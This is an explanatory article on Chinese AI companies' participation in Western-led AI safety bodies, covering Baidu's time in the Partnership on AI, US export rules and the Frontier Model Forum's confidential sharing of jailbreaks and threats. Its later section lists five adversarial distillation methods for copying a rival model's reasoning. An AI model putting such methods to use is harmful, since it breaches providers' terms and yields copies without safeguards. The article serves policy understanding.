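# Chinese AI companies in Western-led industry safety bodies

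## What industry safety bodies are and what membership means

An industry safety body is an organisation that companies mostly run or fund, and whose stated purpose includes making artificial intelligence (AI) safer. Companies in North America and Europe have founded several since 2016. Most host discussions and publish recommendations. One, the Frontier Model Forum, also gives its members a confidential channel to warn each other about attacks on their models and about dangerous capabilities. The same companies belong to many other organisations, which write shared software, technical standards and performance tests.

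Many Chinese companies belong to those other organisations, but few have joined the safety bodies. In September 2026 three joined the PyTorch Foundation, which looks after PyTorch, a software library that AI developers around the world use to build and train models. According to The Stack's *PyTorch Foundation adds Chinese tech trio as members*, Alibaba Cloud, which develops the Qwen models, and the chip company Cambricon took the highest tier of membership, which Huawei had held since 2023. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Alibaba Cloud, Cambricon join PyTorch Foundation board* that this tier carries a seat on the governing board and another on the technical council. No Chinese company, however, is known to have joined the Frontier Model Forum. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that it had six member firms, all American.

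The contrast is real, but membership means very different things in the two organisations, which partly explains it.

### Five kinds of body

The clearest way to tell these organisations apart is by what passes between the members.

Members of a discussion forum share mostly opinion and experience, and most of it becomes public. The main example is the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies together with universities and civil society groups. Organisations can apply at any time of year, the board must approve every application, and each for-profit partner then makes an annual charitable contribution, according to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* page. Partners can join the discussions and promise little beyond the contribution. Board directors have no say over the substance of individual projects, a rule meant to stop the founding companies from bending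 recommendations towards their own profits.

A confidential information-sharing body works the other way round, because its value depends on outsiders not seeing what the members exchange. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page describes an agreement that the members signed in March 2025. It covers three categories:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards)
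- threats, such as the identity and methods of people trying to steal or manipulate a model
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum pay the fees that fund the whole organisation, and their representatives make up its operating board, according to its *Our mission* page. They also promise more than partners in a discussion forum do. Under the criteria on the Forum's *Membership* page, a firm must publicly acknowledge that the most advanced models pose risks to public safety, publish its guidelines for handling those risks, take part in the Forum's activities and commit to at least three years of financial support. Each new member learns how to break the others' models, so existing members have reason to be cautious about any applicant, wherever it comes from.

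Benchmarking consortia design tests and publish the results. MLCommons is best known for MLPerf, which measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models, and it also produces a safety benchmark called AILuminate. Its *Get Involved* page lists dues of $90,000 a year for a company with 500 or more employees, plus an equal joining fee. For a company with 10 to 499 employees, the annual dues and joining fee are $18,000 each, and academics join free. Members help design the tests, submit their own systems for measurement and vote in elections. They sign a contributor licence agreement, which settles the rights in their contributions, before they join a working group. A large government agency or nonprofit pays the full $90,000 as an "observer" and gets no vote.

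Members of a technical standards coalition circulate draft specifications until they agree on one that lets their products work together. Voting rights can depend closely on membership fees. At SNIA, which writes standards for data storage, a Platinum member pays $50,000 a year and has the final vote on releases; a Gold member pays $25,000 and votes on whether to publish a standard; a Silver member pays $5,000 and votes on neither. Standards bodies usually also require members to disclose or license any patents that the standard would need. The most important standards coalition for AI safety is the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Its standard defines Content Credentials, signed metadata that records how someone made and edited an image, video or sound file.

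The last group is the open-source foundations, which hold money, trademarks and infrastructure for software that anyone may use. Membership of the PyTorch Foundation costs $350,000 a year at Platinum level and $150,000 at Gold. Members must also belong to its parent organisation, the Linux Foundation, and Platinum members sign up for two years. The charter attached to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Participation Agreement*, amended in January 2026, gives every Platinum member one seat on the governing board, while Gold members share one seat for every three of them. The board approves the budget and elects officers. It can also remove PyTorch's lead maintainer by a four-fifths vote, but the charter otherwise keeps it out of technical management, including the rules for contributing code and the choice of licence.

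Huawei's seat therefore gives it a say over the foundation's budgets, events and general direction, but much less over what goes into PyTorch. It gives Huawei no private view of the code, which is public. "Governing core AI software" overstates the role, which requires far less trust from the other members than the Forum's agreement does.

Of these organisations, the Partnership and the Forum are safety bodies by their stated purposes. MLCommons is partly one, through its work on measuring AI risk. C2PA is a borderline case because provenance data helps people recognise synthetic media but does not show whether a model is dangerous. The PyTorch Foundation is not a safety body.

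### Joining, signing, sponsoring and contributing

A member is a company that has joined a body under its rules, usually pays dues, and has access or votes that non-members lack. Companies can also attach their names to a body's work less formally, without joining, and press releases often don't make the distinction clear.

The loosest form of involvement is endorsing a document. Companies that support *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, the Partnership on AI's recommendations on AI-generated images, video and sound, agree to take part in a "community of practice" and to supply one case example a year. The Partnership does not audit or certify them. These companies are supporters, or signatories, of the framework. A signature shows that a company has endorsed the recommendations but does not show whether it has acted on them.

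Sponsors normally give money and get no vote, but this depends on each body's rules. LDBC (2023), a benchmarking council registered in England, has a class of members called "Sponsor Members", which included Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, and Beijing Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business. Like LDBC's other organisational members, these sponsors help set policy and appoint the directors, so they have more power than many ordinary members of other bodies.

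People can also contribute without their employer joining. The PyTorch Foundation accepts individual contributors who have no membership. MLCommons sets no access requirement for its AI Risk and Reliability working group, which builds the AILuminate safety benchmark. An engineer at a Chinese company could work on that benchmark even if the company was not a member. Membership lists are the best public evidence of who takes part, but they don't show this kind of individual participation.

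### Which bodies are Western-led, and which companies are Chinese

A body is Western-led if companies based in North America or Europe founded it and mainly govern it, whatever its wider membership. The Partnership on AI clearly qualifies because its original grants came from Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft. A Western-led body with both Western and Chinese companies as members, such as the PyTorch Foundation, is a mixed-membership body.

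A Chinese company is one with its headquarters or its controlling parent in mainland China. A US Commerce Department rule of November 2026 on remote access to advanced chips uses a similar test. It applies to companies that are headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For US export controls, though, "China" includes Hong Kong.

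Three cases strain the definition:

- TikTok has its headquarters outside China, so it counts as Chinese only for as long as ByteDance, in Beijing, controls it, and it remains a disputed case.
- Lenovo has its legal home in Hong Kong and main offices in both Beijing and North Carolina, and it counts as Chinese because of the Beijing headquarters and its largest shareholder, Legend Holdings, which is also there.
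- A Hong Kong university does not count, since it is neither a company nor on the mainland, although American export rules would treat it as Chinese.

The Partnership on AI has admitted Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and governance, as a partner. This shows that the Partnership is willing to admit a Chinese organisation. But Concordia does not train large models, so we can infer little from its admission about Chinese frontier developers, meaning companies that train general-purpose models at or near the highest current level of capability.

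### What US export rules restrict

Most of the bodies described above are American or have American members, so US export controls apply to what those members hand over. The rule that comes up most often is the Entity List, a list of foreign companies, institutions and individuals to which nobody may send specified goods, software or technology without a licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains it. Under its rules, BIS lists organisations that it reasonably believes are involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved. A committee of officials from several departments, chaired by Commerce, generally makes the decisions. Huawei has been on the list since May 2019.

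BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated in November 2025) confirm that an American company may still deal with a company on the Entity List, though BIS regards any such transaction as a red flag and advises caution. Transferring items covered by the export regulations to a listed company requires a licence, and the usual policy is to presume denial. Paying membership dues or appearing on a member list is not in itself an export of technology, but sharing information can be. If an American engineer releases controlled source code or technology to an employee of a listed company, that may require a licence even when both are in the United States, so a working-group call could raise the same legal question as a shipment.

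The list also covers fewer companies than people tend to assume. A Chinese company that is not on it faces only the ordinary controls, which depend on the item, its use and its destination. A listing does not automatically cover separately incorporated subsidiaries or sister companies. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule that would extend listings to affiliates in which listed companies own 50 percent or more, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps that rule suspended until 10 January 2027.

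Open-source foundations can operate under these export rules because the rules exclude published information. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, excludes unclassified technology or software once someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further spread. This can be done by posting it on an open website, putting it in a public library or handing it out at a conference open to interested members of the public. The exclusion does not cover some encryption software or files that a machine can use directly to make firearms. Code in a public repository normally qualifies, so an American company can work on it alongside Huawei, but a document that circulates only among paying members does not qualify.

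MLCommons' membership terms allow companies on the Entity List to join but limit them to what it calls "Open Initiatives". The late 2024 version of its *Join Our Community* was worded more strictly and let listed companies take part only as affiliates, who can follow open working groups but cannot speak in them or submit results.

Standards work has its own exemption from US export controls. According to BIS's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* (2024), uncertainty over the controls led American companies to stop sharing information in international standards bodies where listed companies were present, and standards bodies began to see the United States as a poor place to meet. BIS judged that losing American influence was a greater danger than releasing some low-level technology. It issued a series of rules, the latest in July 2024, that let companies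 release such technology and software, along with certain cryptographic items, to listed companies for work on a standard that is already public or that the participants intend to publish. SPEC (2025), a consortium that benchmarks computer systems, had created a separate International Standards Group to keep standards work apart from its other projects. Listed companies can now join that group and license the server-efficiency test it maintains.

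The Forum's confidential exchanges fit neither exemption well, because members do not publish what they share and most of it is not a draft standard. Some warnings would probably not count as controlled "technology", but if a member were on the Entity List, the Forum's lawyers would constantly have to determine which ones did. The Entity List would not be an obstacle for an unlisted Chinese developer, so export law can explain only some of the absences from the Forum.

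### Four levels of achievement

Whether a body has Chinese members matters less if the body achieves nothing. Its work can get as far as any of four levels:

1. Contact: people from the member companies meet or exchange information.
2. Joint output: they produce something together, such as a standard, a benchmark or a set of recommendations.
3. Adoption: members put that output, or the information they have exchanged, to use in their own products or procedures.
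4. Measured change: someone shows that the companies' conduct, or the risk itself, is different as a result.

The Partnership's framework for synthetic media is a joint output. The yearly case examples can provide evidence of adoption, although each company writes its own and nobody audits them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which had helped them improve their safety and security. If this self-report is accurate, it would put the Forum at the third level.

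Evidence is harder to find towards the top of the scale. Outsiders can read a published standard, but they seldom learn what a company changed after a private warning, and a confidential body may do useful work that leaves no public trace. The level also describes the body as a whole, so in a mixed-membership body the Chinese member's role needs separate evidence. A benchmark may spread through an entire industry even if the Chinese member sat in the open meetings and contributed nothing.

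## Baidu in the Partnership on AI, 2018 to 2020

Baidu, the Beijing company behind China's leading search engine, is the only mainland Chinese AI developer known to have been a partner in the Partnership on AI. It joined in October 2018 and had left by June 2020. Baidu gave cost as its reason, while outside observers pointed to worsening relations between the United States and China. Baidu may also have left because it got little out of being a partner. This explanation best fits the public evidence, although political worries may have made the decision easier.

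### How the Partnership began and who ran it

Researchers from Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and Google's AI unit DeepMind announced the Partnership on 28 September 2016 at IBM's Watson headquarters in New York (Google DeepMind, 2016). The founders wanted to work out best practices for AI, improve public understanding of it and provide an open platform for discussion, according to McGill University's *Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM join forces to set guidelines* (2016). Apple joined in January 2017.

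They also published eight tenets, including commitments to protect people's privacy and security, to make AI research accountable to a broad range of people, and to support open research on the ethical, social, economic and legal effects of AI. The tenets are general principles, and partners promise only to "endeavor to uphold" them.

The founders planned from the start to share control with outsiders. Fortune (2016) reported that academics and people from nonprofits would fill the board seats that the companies did not take. The bylaws now require equal numbers of company and nonprofit directors. Six nonprofit directors joined the first six company directors, and Google and DeepMind take turns in a single seat. The Partnership on AI treats its main corporate funding as general donations, which a company cannot tie to a particular project.

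Companies that joined the Partnership later, as Baidu did, could take part in its projects but did not automatically get a board seat. The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* list each year's directors, and no known Baidu executive is among those for 2018, 2019 or 2020.

### What each side wanted

The Partnership on AI (2018) announced on 16 October 2018 that Baidu had joined, and called it the first member from China. The Partnership already had more than 70 members. WARC pointed out that one of them was the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, so Baidu was more precisely the first member from mainland China.

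Baidu's membership appealed to the Partnership mainly because it extended the group's reach into China. The Partnership's executive director, Terah Lyons, said that any conversation about the future of AI was incomplete without China. The Partnership described Baidu's admission as the beginning of its own entry into the country and said it would add other Chinese members, both companies and civil society organisations.

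Baidu's president, Ya-Qin Zhang, said the company wanted to join the global discussion, share what it knew and learn from its peers abroad. Joining could also improve Baidu's reputation. The announcement named its self-driving platform, voice assistant and cloud service, and said Baidu was committed to "the highest ethical standards" across all its products. As evidence of Baidu's concern for safety, the announcement cited the company's *Apollo Pilot Safety Report* of July 2018, which recommended practices for self-driving systems.

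Baidu's admission attracted attention partly because the United States and China were already in a trade war. CNN (2018) noted that technology was central to the dispute and that China banned some of the companies Baidu was joining. Synced's *China Gets a Piece of PAI* (2018) argued that Baidu would broaden the Partnership's understanding of AI and its ethics, since Chinese companies were already using the technology widely in fields such as healthcare and transport.

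### What Baidu did as a partner

The Partnership had three working groups open when Baidu arrived:

- AI, Labor, and the Economy
- Safety-Critical AI
- Fair, Transparent, and Accountable AI.

The Partnership was planning further work on the social influence of AI, collaboration between people and AI systems, and AI for social good. The announcement said that Baidu's "AI leaders" would join the working groups and contribute to research, but it did not name them or say which groups they would join. The Safety-Critical AI group would have been a natural fit for Baidu's self-driving engineers.

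No available source names a Baidu employee who sat in a Partnership on AI working group, or identifies a paper, recommendation or dataset to which Baidu contributed. The partnership's *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2020), which covers the only full calendar year of Baidu's membership, mentions the company once, in the list of partners.

The Partnership ran 25 workshops in eight cities that year and brought more than 200 people to its annual meeting in London. It also listed Beijing among the places where it had gathered members of its community, but did not say who came or what they discussed. Baidu may well have attended, since its headquarters are in the city.

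The Partnership's silence about Baidu is weaker evidence of inactivity than it first appears, because the Partnership said almost nothing about most of its corporate partners. Of the 23 for-profit partners, only DeepMind and Sony are mentioned outside the list, DeepMind for funding a fellowship and Sony in a quotation from one of its executives. Baidu was about as visible as Apple or Samsung. Its staff could have attended every meeting of a working group without any public record of it.

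### The exit and the cost of membership

WIRED reported on 18 June 2020 that Baidu had left the Partnership. The exact date is not public, but the Partnership still listed Baidu as a partner on 30 January 2020, so the membership lasted between 15 and 20 months. Baidu would probably have made one or two annual contributions in that time.

Baidu did not criticise the Partnership in public. IndiaAI reported that the company had cited financial constraints. It also quoted a statement in which Baidu said it shared the Partnership's vision and was "in discussions about renewing our membership". The wording suggests that Baidu had let its membership expire without paying for another year, rather than resigning.

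The Partnership does not publish what each company pays, but its accounts give a rough upper limit on the average. In January 2020 it projected revenue of $8.14 million for 2019. If the 23 for-profit partners had supplied all of it, they would have paid an average of about $354,000 each. The true average must have been lower, because charitable foundations also gave money.

The final revenue for 2019 was $6.14 million, well below the projection. Revenue from a single year can also be unrepresentative, since the founders' original grants covered several years and the Partnership may have recorded them unevenly. One way to allow for this is to average the revenue in the tax filings for 2017 to 2019, which gives almost the same ceiling as the projection.

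| Revenue used | Amount | Highest possible average for 23 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership's projection for 2019 | $8.14 million | $354,000 |
| Tax filing for 2019 | $6.14 million | $267,000 |
| Yearly average of tax filings, 2017 to 2019 | $7.95 million | $346,000 |

A more realistic figure may be less than half the ceiling. In 2025, companies supplied 53 percent of the Partnership's revenue. If they supplied the same share in 2019, their average contribution that year was about $142,000. The founding companies probably paid more than the others, so Baidu may have paid less than the average. But the list also included small start-ups that probably paid much less than a company of Baidu's size, so Baidu may have paid more.

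On any of these figures, Baidu could afford to stay. Its 2019 revenue was $15.4 billion, according to *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. A contribution of $354,000 is about 0.002 percent of that.

Baidu's explanation could still be true. The manager who decides on a membership usually has a fixed budget and compares the fee with other uses of that budget, not with the whole company's revenue. Participation also takes staff time. But cost cannot be the full explanation, because a company of this size drops a fee of a few hundred thousand dollars when it thinks the membership is worth less than that. The size of the fee does not explain why Baidu thought so.

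The Partnership ended 2019 with net assets of $12.8 million, enough to cover about 21 months of spending at that year's rate. If the fee had been the only obstacle, the Partnership could probably have offered a discount to keep its one Chinese company. Whether it offered one is not public.

### The political explanation

Many people suspected that politics was the real reason. Paul Triolo, who was then following Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Eurasia Group, called the subject a "hot potato" in WIRED's report. In October 2019, the US Commerce Department had added several other Chinese AI companies, including SenseTime and Megvii, to the Entity List.

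The listings did not stop Baidu from remaining a partner, since Baidu was not on the list and even a listed company may pay membership dues. Any effect would have been indirect. Baidu's managers may have feared that the company would be listed next, or that people in China would object to it supporting an American-led body while the US government was punishing its competitors.

The timing partly supports this explanation. WIRED reported hopes that Baidu would return in 2021, which suggests that memberships followed the calendar year. If so, 2020 was the first year for which Baidu had to renew after the October listings.

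Other facts count against it. Baidu had joined the Partnership during a trade war, so it was evidently willing to tolerate a fair amount of political tension. It also kept joining American organisations. On 30 June 2020, 12 days after WIRED's report, the Open Invention Network (2020) announced that Baidu had become a member. This group, based in North Carolina, asks members not to use certain patents against each other's open-source software.

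Baidu was therefore not withdrawing from American industry bodies in general. The comparison with the Open Invention Network is limited, because membership there is free and software patents are much less sensitive than the ethics of AI. Baidu's decision would also be consistent with trying to save money.

The Partnership doesn't appear to have turned against Chinese participants. The Carnegie-Tsinghua Center for Global Policy, a joint project of an American think tank and Tsinghua University in Beijing, was not on the January 2020 partner list but was on the next one, in February 2021, so it seems to have joined within about a year of Baidu's exit. If politics caused that exit, the pressure more likely came from Baidu's side or from the American or Chinese government than from the Partnership.

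### Whether membership was worth having

The Partnership on AI listed 17 industry partners in its report on 2020. Baidu had left, and so had six non-Chinese companies from the earlier list: Cogitai, Element AI, Ernst & Young, Health Catalyst, PayPal and Salesforce.

All seven founding companies stayed, counting Google and DeepMind separately and Apple as a founder. Of the 16 other companies on the January 2020 list, seven were gone about a year later, including Baidu. (The New York Times had only moved to a new category for media.) By the time of the Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026), only Intel, OpenAI and Sony remained of the 16.

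Companies that had not helped found the Partnership were therefore quite likely to leave, wherever they came from, so Baidu's exit needs no explanation specific to China. Some caution is warranted because some of the companies that left were start-ups, which often close or get bought, and because the pandemic put pressure on budgets throughout 2020. But Ernst & Young, PayPal and Salesforce were large, established companies, so they are a better comparison for Baidu.

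The Partnership's programme also offered Baidu less than it offered an American company. One of its main publications in 2019 was about the tools that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. The Partnership took partners to Montgomery, Alabama, to learn about the history of slavery and mass imprisonment in the United States. Both were reasonable choices for an organisation based in San Francisco, but they had little to do with Baidu's business.

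The Partnership on AI recommended visa policies that would help AI researchers travel, which could have benefited Chinese scientists in particular. It was also developing a standard way to document machine learning systems, and its researchers had built SafeLife, an environment for testing whether AI agents can complete a task without damaging their surroundings.

However, the Partnership published most of this work, so Baidu could read and use it without being a partner. Membership added influence over the work, contact with the other partners and a better reputation. Baidu had no known seat on the board, and much of the benefit to its reputation probably came with the announcement in 2018. The founders had more reason to stay, because they had board seats and were publicly identified with the project.

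This explanation is compatible with the other two. Baidu may have joined mainly for the publicity and found the meetings of little use. When the renewal fee came due, it may have decided not to pay, partly because belonging to an American group could cause trouble at home that year.

Attendance records from the working groups would be the most useful evidence for deciding between the explanations for Baidu's departure. If Baidu's staff stopped coming before October 2019, they probably found the meetings unhelpful. If they attended regularly until the Entity List additions that month and then stopped, politics would look more important. If they were still active in the spring of 2020, cost would be a more plausible reason.

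The renewal letters would also help, because they would show whether the Partnership offered a lower fee and whether Baidu refused it. A list of the other memberships Baidu dropped that year would be useful too. Dropping Chinese and American memberships alike would suggest that Baidu needed to save money, while dropping only American AI groups would suggest political caution. Neither Baidu nor the Partnership has published any of these records.

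### What happened afterwards

Baidu does not appear to have returned. It is missing from the partner lists of February 2021 and March 2026. The Partnership did not mention Baidu's exit in its report on 2020.

Baidu stayed active in industry groups at home. In June 2021 it brought together 36 Chinese technology companies in an alliance to develop AI applications, according to Table.Media's *Baidu forms AI alliance with DiDi, Huawei and Megvii* (2021). Baidu's chief technology officer, Wang Haifeng, became its chairman. The alliance had a commercial purpose, so it was not a replacement for the Partnership, but it shows that Baidu was willing to commit a senior executive's time to an industry group that it led and that served its business.

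The Partnership's plan to recruit more Chinese companies also appears to have failed, since no other mainland Chinese company is on either public list. TikTok, whose status as a Chinese company is disputed, later supported the Partnership's work on synthetic media but is not on the 2026 list of partners.

The Partnership now has more than 140 partners in 17 countries. The founding companies are still partners, alongside OpenAI, Adobe, Intel and Sony. Several newer corporate partners, including Mastercard, JPMorganChase and the IKEA retailer Ingka Group, mainly use AI rather than develop it. Most of the other partners are universities, charities, research institutes and media organisations.

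Anthropic, one of the leading American frontier developers, is not on the list either, so a Chinese developer's absence in 2026 is less significant than it would be if all the leading Western companies were members. The list also does not include everyone who takes part. Salesforce, which left in 2020, is still not on it, but in the same report a Salesforce executive praised the company's collaboration in one of the Partnership's steering committees.

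Two partners on the 2026 list have close links to mainland China: the Carnegie-Tsinghua Center and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing. When Concordia joined, it told the Partnership on AI that its work included advising leading AI companies. It could therefore pass the Partnership's recommendations on to Chinese developers, and Chinese views back to the Partnership. There is no public evidence yet that a Chinese company has changed anything as a result.

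### How far the collaboration got

Baidu's membership probably reached the first of the four levels of achievement, contact. Baidu joined under the Partnership's rules, and its staff could meet staff from the American companies. The evidence for even this level is indirect, because no public source describes a specific meeting that Baidu attended.

The Partnership reached the second level, joint output, while Baidu was a partner. The Partnership published its report on criminal justice and its recommendations on visas in 2019, and continued to develop its documentation standard. But no public evidence connects Baidu with any of this work. Some of the work most relevant to safety came after WIRED reported Baidu's exit. The Partnership announced a public SafeLife competition in October 2020 and launched the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports about AI failures, that November.

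The third level is adoption, and no Baidu product or procedure is known to have followed the Partnership's recommendations. Nor has anyone measured a change in Baidu's conduct or in the risks from its systems, which would be the fourth level. Baidu published its best-documented safety work from this period, the *Apollo Pilot Safety Report*, three months before it joined the Partnership.

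## Who belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and what its members share

Baidu could use most of the Partnership on AI's work without being a partner. The Frontier Model Forum also publishes much of its work, but outsiders have no access to its confidential channel. In 2026 OpenAI confirmed that members were also using the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models, which American AI companies associate especially with China.

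### Founding, money and mandates

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. In its launch announcement, the Forum invited other developers of frontier models to take part if they were willing to collaborate on safety, and it did not rule out any country (Frontier Model Forum, 2023). According to the dated list on the Forum's *Publications* page, Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024. The list includes no announcement of any other new member up to the summer of 2026.

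The Forum has three mandates: to share information about risks, develop best practices for the industry and advance the science of AI safety. It also pays for outside research. In his written testimony to Congress, *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) put the total at more than $10 million for security research and evaluations.

The Forum registered under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers trade associations. A trade association may exist to promote its members' common business interests, whereas a charity such as the Partnership on AI must mainly serve the public. Trade associations may also lobby, but the Forum has a policy against it. Meserole told the subcommittee that he would not advocate specific policies, although he asked for clearer guidance on competition law and export controls.

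Because members fill the operating board, they would presumably decide whether to admit a Chinese applicant.

### The member list in late 2026

The Frontier Model Forum's website listed six members in June 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's brief of 12 May 2026, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists the same six, as does Meserole's testimony of 4 June.

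The evidence after June is less clear. In the autumn the Forum released a system for rating jailbreaks. Its announcement, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, quotes executives from five of the six companies, but none from Meta.

The missing quotation is weak evidence that Meta has left. The announcement does not mention a departure, and Meta may have taken no part in the framework or may not have supplied a quotation. The safest count for December 2026 is six members, with Meta's membership unconfirmed since June.

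Many AI companies from outside China are also absent from the Forum. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. All six Forum members signed. The other ten signatories were Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer; Mistral AI of France; Cohere of Canada; Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea; two organisations from the United Arab Emirates; and IBM, Inflection AI and xAI of the United States.

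None of the ten is known to have joined the Forum, and it is not public whether any applied. An explanation specific to China therefore can't account for the whole pattern. The Forum's few members are large American companies, and most of the world's AI developers are outside it.

### How the information-sharing agreement works

The Forum took 20 months to turn its mandate for information sharing into a signed agreement. It began with small trials, helping to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models. Meanwhile, it worked with the members' technical experts and lawyers to settle what the members could share and what legal protection they would need. All the members had signed by 28 March 2025, when the Forum published *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

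A member that finds a problem can choose whether to tell the others, but the agreement covers only information in the three categories already described. The table gives more of the Forum's examples, and its last column adds how a recipient who ignored the rules could use the information.

| Category | Examples | Possible misuse by a recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, other inputs designed to make a model fail, harmful examples planted in training data | Attacking other members' models before they fix the flaw |
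| Threats | Suspected attackers, their methods, technical traces of an attack | Tipping off the attackers, who could then change their methods |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, acting without human direction | Learning which dangerous abilities rival models have and how to bring them out |

The information then goes only to other members, through a confidential channel. The Forum designed the legal terms to protect the companies' intellectual property and keep the exchange within competition law, which limits what rivals may tell each other.

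The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety or security. A company may use a warning to improve its safeguards, design tests for its models, prepare for an incident or look for the same weakness in its own systems. It may also generate training data from the information, but only to close known safety gaps. None of the nine uses covers training a more capable model on the information or probing a rival's product.

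These limits are hard to check from outside the receiving company. If a member used a rival's warning to improve its own product, the rival would probably never find out. The Forum does not mention audits or penalties in its public descriptions of the agreement, though the contract may provide for them.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* gave the first account of what members had exchanged. Besides the security flaws and jailbreak collections already mentioned, members had shared improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to write guidance on "dual-use prompts" in biology and cybersecurity, which are requests that could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. It had built datasets to test how models respond to them.

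The report does not show how many warnings members sent, whether all six took part, or how quickly anyone fixed a flaw.

### Why membership is more sensitive than in a discussion forum

Suppose OpenAI discovers a prompt that makes its model help with a cyberattack, and suspects the prompt works on other companies' models too. A useful warning has to describe the prompt, which gives every recipient a working attack on the other companies' models until those models are fixed.

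Partners in the Partnership on AI do not routinely receive anything like this. One dishonest Forum member could do real damage, and the others might not be able to tell which company was responsible.

Sharing information about threats raises a problem more specific to China. Meserole told Congress that hackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents in their operations. American companies would hesitate to send a warning about a Chinese state-linked group to a company that the Chinese government could pressure, even if that company had always behaved well.

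Because sharing is voluntary, members that distrusted a newcomer could send fewer warnings even if nothing had leaked. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear that it will put them at a competitive disadvantage. Admitting a Chinese developer could therefore leave all members, including the new one, with less information.

This argument applies to any distrusted company, and the existing members are fierce competitors. They signed the agreement anyway, which suggests that narrow categories of shared information and legal protections can overcome a good deal of rivalry. Those measures may not overcome a conflict between governments. The companies that signed are all subject to American courts and have no reason to expect a foreign government to demand their secrets from a fellow member.

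### The use of the Forum against distillation

Distillation means training one AI model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". Companies often distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In adversarial distillation, someone trains a student on the outputs of another company's model in breach of that company's terms.

The Forum published a brief on the subject, the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, on 23 February 2026. The brief does not name China or any company. It describes five methods:

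- asking the teacher to write out its reasoning on hard problems, then using the questions, answers and reasoning as training data
- giving the teacher a draft chain of reasoning and asking it to criticise and improve the draft
- asking the teacher to grade answers and explain how it arrived at each grade
- training a third model to tell the student's answers from the teacher's, and adjusting the student until the third model can't distinguish them
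- collecting the teacher's replies to carefully chosen prompts and training the student on them.

The first three target the model's reasoning, which companies usually don't show users in full. All five also have innocent uses, so companies find it hard to tell distillation from ordinary use. For example, a teacher might ask a model to explain a grade, or a student might ask it to improve a proof.

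Each company sees only its own traffic, so someone who spreads requests across several providers may look like an ordinary customer to each of them. Sharing information could help companies detect this.

On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation by Chinese competitors. The report cited unnamed "people familiar with the matter". A longer version, Bloomberg's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026), added that OpenAI had confirmed it was taking part. OpenAI also pointed to a memo in which it told Congress that the Chinese company DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

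Bloomberg described neither a joint announcement nor a plan for public reports, but some later accounts went further. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, stated that the three companies had announced a plan to detect Chinese efforts and report on them publicly.

Meserole gave Congress a first-hand account two months later. According to the transcript in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, he said the Forum had needed to be cautious under competition law even in discussing how to identify distillation, and that its members had not discussed how to counter it.

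This supports Bloomberg's central claim that members used the Forum to work on detection. It also shows that the work was limited in June. Members could compare signs of distillation, but there is no evidence that they agreed to block the same customers or take any other joint action. Companies can also act alone. A Google executive told the same hearing that in January the company had disrupted a network that more than 500 hacking groups and other "threat actors" had used, partly for distillation and partly to hide their locations.

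There is a serious safety argument for this work, because a student model can acquire the teacher model's ability to write code or solve scientific problems without its safeguards. If the student's developer then releases it for anyone to download, the company that made the teacher can't stop criminals from using it. Meserole also told Congress that state-linked hackers could use the copied capabilities against the United States.

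On this view, adversarial distillation fits under "threats" in the 2025 agreement, a category that covers attempts to gain unauthorised access to models. The fit is imperfect because someone who distils a model may have paid for an ordinary account and broken only the rules on how customers may use the outputs.

The companies also have a strong commercial motive. According to Bloomberg, American developers worry that imitations will undercut their prices and take their customers, and an unnamed source said US officials estimate the losses at billions of dollars in annual profit. Whether distillation is considered acceptable also usually depends partly on commercial intent. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, wrote in Senate testimony that people largely see the practice as legitimate if researchers are not trying to build a commercial competitor.

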